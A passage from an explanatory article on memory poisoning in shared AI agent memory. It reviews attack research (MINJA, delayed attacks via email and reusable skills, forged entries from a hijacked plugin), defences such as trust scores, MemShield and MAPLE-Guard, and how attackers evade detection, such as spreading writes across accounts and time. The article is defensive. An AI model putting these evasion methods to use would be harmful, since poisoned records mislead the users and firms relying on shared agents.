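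The size of the store matters less than the number of honest records about the attacker's subject. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard in a real hospital, where a system could hold millions of records. But a patient admitted this morning has no earlier records to compete with the attacker's, and neither does a supplier that Alder started using this week. In earlier tests, Dong and colleagues varied the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100, none about the attacker's subject. Attack success fell from 69% to 31% on MIMIC-III but stayed above 80% on eICU and in the shop.

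MINJA's headline figures therefore apply to a persistent attacker and a subject on which the store has no honest records. Two honest records on the same subject can cut the rate by about 90% when the attacker sends only two requests. Neither experiment tested fifteen hostile requests against a store with many honest records about the same patient, which is what a determined attacker in a busy hospital would attempt.

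### Trust scores that no threshold could fix

Sunil and colleagues also built two defences. The first screens requests for suspicious wording, then checks whether the agent's answer and any code it wrote are safe and relevant. Each failed check lowers a trust score, and the agent saves the record only if the score is high enough. The second gives each proposed record a score from 0 to 1, partly by checking the answer against the known correct one. It also lowers the scores of stored records as they age and keeps low-scoring ones out of the prompt.

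The researchers ran both defences together against 101 hostile requests, once with each of two models. With GPT-4o mini, 23 records reached the scoring stage, and none scored above 0.4. The system rejected them all, including the legitimate ones, so the memory contained no poisoned records only because it was empty.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 151 records reached that stage. The system rejected 69, which scored 0.28 to 0.40, and stored 82, all with a perfect score of 1.0. Of those 82, 54 were hostile.

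Sunil and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold carefully to balance the risk of storing poisoned entries against that of rejecting good ones. Their Gemini results suggest that calibration wouldn't have helped. No record scored between 0.40 and 1.0, so every threshold in that range would have stored the same 54 hostile and 28 honest records. A threshold that excluded the hostile records would also have excluded the honest ones, because their scores were identical. Ageing couldn't separate them either, since records of the same age lose trust at the same rate.

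The underlying problem is that the score mostly measured the model's confidence. The researchers suggest checking a claim such as "this patient's data has moved" against a database the agent can't change. This check would have caught these attacks, and it needs no threshold.

### Honest users can mislead each other

A shared memory can also cause harm without an attacker. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents conventions that were reasonable for one user, then had another user ask a related question. For example, one user wanted "last year" to mean the past twelve months, and the agent later applied that meaning for a user who meant the calendar year. The first user's convention changed the second user's result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The researchers chose conventions and questions that could conflict, so ordinary requests would go wrong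 less often.

They then had a model remove personal conventions from each interaction before storage. In a workplace chat, this cut the rate from 57% to 6%. In the two medical databases, the rate fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the cleaned records still contained program code that applied the old convention. On eICU, nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers, which a user would have no reason to question.

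This weakens the case for judging a shared entry only by whether it is hostile. "Count invoices by payment date" may be right for Alder's cash report but wrong for its tax return, even if the bookkeeper who wrote it is trusted.

### Looking for coordinated accounts

An attacker who wants to outnumber honest records has to write several entries, and the pattern of those writes may reveal the attack. MemShield, by Deshmukh and Das, examines the metadata of the entries that a search has just returned and calculates three numbers:

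- **Burst:** the share of pairs of entries that were written close together in time.
- **Writer overlap:** one minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries.
- **Context overlap:** the largest share of entries that came from the same context, such as a session.

In the MemShield example, a search returns four entries. One account wrote three of them within four seconds in one session, and the fourth is a legitimate definition from an older source. Three of the six possible pairs are close in time, so the burst score is 0.50. The four entries have two writers, so the writer overlap is also 0.50. The context overlap is 0.75. MemShield combines these into a score of 0.91, above its threshold of 0.78, and flags the results. If the metadata check flags nothing, a language model judges each entry by its content.

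Deshmukh and Das tested this on 48 combinations of model, search method and dataset. The language-model judge alone caught 38% of poisoned search results on average. MemShield caught 99%, as did the metadata check, which doesn't call a model.

MemShield also flagged 9.6% of clean search results, slightly above the limit of about 8.2% that Deshmukh and Das give in their abstract. This is probably because the limit covers only the judge, and the metadata check adds more false alarms. An agent that searches its memory 100 times a day would trigger about ten false alarms a day.

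In a small office the rate could be much higher. Suppose one bookkeeper at Alder saves notes on all the suppliers during the month-end session, and a later search returns four of those notes. The burst and the context overlap are both 1 and the writer overlap is 0.75, so the bookkeeper looks more suspicious on all three measures than the attacker in the example.

Attackers can also adapt. MemShield caught 73% of poisoned results when attackers used different accounts, 87% when they spread their writes over time, and 47% when they evaded all three measures. Deshmukh and Das say that an attack that evades all three amounts to a single-entry attack, which they exclude. That seems too generous to the defence, because someone who writes one note a month from each of three accounts still ends up with three entries that agree with each other and can outvote an honest one.

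These measures can't detect a lone attacker who plants one entry and waits. Alder's fraudulent account number is that kind of entry. It has one writer and one date, and it looks like any other note in the store.

### Choosing who shares an entry

Developers can reduce these risks by choosing the scope of each entry, meaning which users, agents or tasks are allowed to read or write it.

| Scope | What sharing gains | Who could poison a reader's agent |
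|---|---|---|
| User | Nothing from other people | Outsiders whose text that user's agent reads |
| Task | Facts about one job | Anyone working on the job, and outsiders they deal with |
| Team | Procedures for similar work | Any member, and outsiders they deal with |
| Organisation | Policies and common facts | Any employee with write access, and outsiders they deal with |
| Agent | Lessons from everyone the agent serves | Any user of the agent, perhaps at another company |

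*Memory*, the documentation for LangChain, a framework for building agents, describes agent-scoped memory as shared across all users. If Alder and Birch used the same bookkeeping agent, this setting would pool their notes by design, even if the vector store worked perfectly. LangChain advises developers to use user scope unless they have a specific reason to share.

Per-user stores block the route MINJA uses, because searches never include another user's records. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could still hijack the victim's account, but that is considerably harder than typing requests into one's own. With separate stores, however, each user's agent can't learn from other users' records.

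Per-user stores, like tenant isolation, do not stop an attack that arrives in a stranger's email to the user and takes effect later. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) reports that leading models remained vulnerable to such delayed attacks even when they resisted attacks within a single request. Reusable skills were the most vulnerable form of storage, which is a problem for organisations because skills are also among the things most worth sharing.

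A sensible compromise is to let many people read shared memory and few write to it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide store that agents can only read, and per-user stores that they can also write to. This prevents attackers from poisoning the organisation-wide store through an agent's conversations, but it also means agents can't use that store to share what they learn.

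GitHub's Copilot programming agents share facts about a software project with everyone who works on it (GitHub, 2026). Copilot records a fact only in response to actions by people with permission to change the project, and it stores the fact with references to the lines of code that support it. An agent checks those lines before using the fact. Copilot doesn't share a user's personal preferences with others, and GitHub deletes entries that go unused for 28 days.

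Developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from sharing the memory.

GitHub also planted false facts that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code, and reports that the agents noticed every time. A careful attacker would cite real code and misdescribe what it implies, which is harder to catch. The permission rule limits who can trigger a write, but the agent may still be reading an outsider's text when it writes, for instance when a trusted developer asks Copilot to review a stranger's contribution. The design still suits software because agents can check memories against the code, whereas Alder has nothing equivalent for most of what it stores.

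### Promotion is a new write

A team can also let its agents write freely to private memory and copy selected entries to the common store later. This copying, called promotion, changes who will rely on the entry, so it needs its own approval. For example, a bookkeeper who tells the agent to remember a shortcut authorises it only for their own work, not for the whole firm.

Xiong and colleagues measured the effect of a separate check when entries are promoted. Their system, MAPLE-Guard, also checks entries when an agent writes them, retrieves them or reuses them from another agent. On questions about long user histories, the full system got 73.6% of tasks right under attack, and 0.9% of honest agents' answers were wrong after a hostile entry had been retrieved. Without the promotion check, those figures worsened to 60.0% and 14.5%. Removing any one of the other checks did less damage.

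The promotion check is also stricter than the others. It rejects entries with a risk score of 0.34 or more, whereas retrieval allows scores up to 0.48, and it rejects anything labelled as coming from outside. However, MAPLE-Guard adjusted its scores using the benchmark's correct answers, which a working agent wouldn't have. In another test, removing those answers lowered the success rate from 88% to 68%.

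A human check costs less per reader as the audience grows. If it costs Alder $20 to confirm a supplier's new account number, that may seem excessive for one user's private note, but it comes to 20 cents each for an entry that 100 people will use. The reviewer should be someone other than the writer, and should see the exact text, its source and who will be able to read it. The promoted entry should also keep its original trust label. If the software relabels it as company knowledge, promotion becomes another way for text from a stranger's email to pass as trusted information.

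In ShareMem, a language model merges each user's new procedures into a common pool, and removing a procedure from the user's memory doesn't necessarily remove it from the pool. That is reasonable when the user no longer needs the procedure, but if the user deleted it because it was poisoned, the software should trace and remove the shared copy too.

Approval can still fail if an attacker takes over an account or program that is allowed to give it. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* describes a hijacked plugin that already has permission to write to memory. Its forged entries carry valid signatures and look ordinary, so they pass both signature checks and searches for unusual content. Forged entries from a thief who took over the account of Alder's reviewer would pass too. Tenant isolation wouldn't stop the thief, because the reviewer's account belongs to Alder. Alder could require a second person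 to approve changes to bank details.
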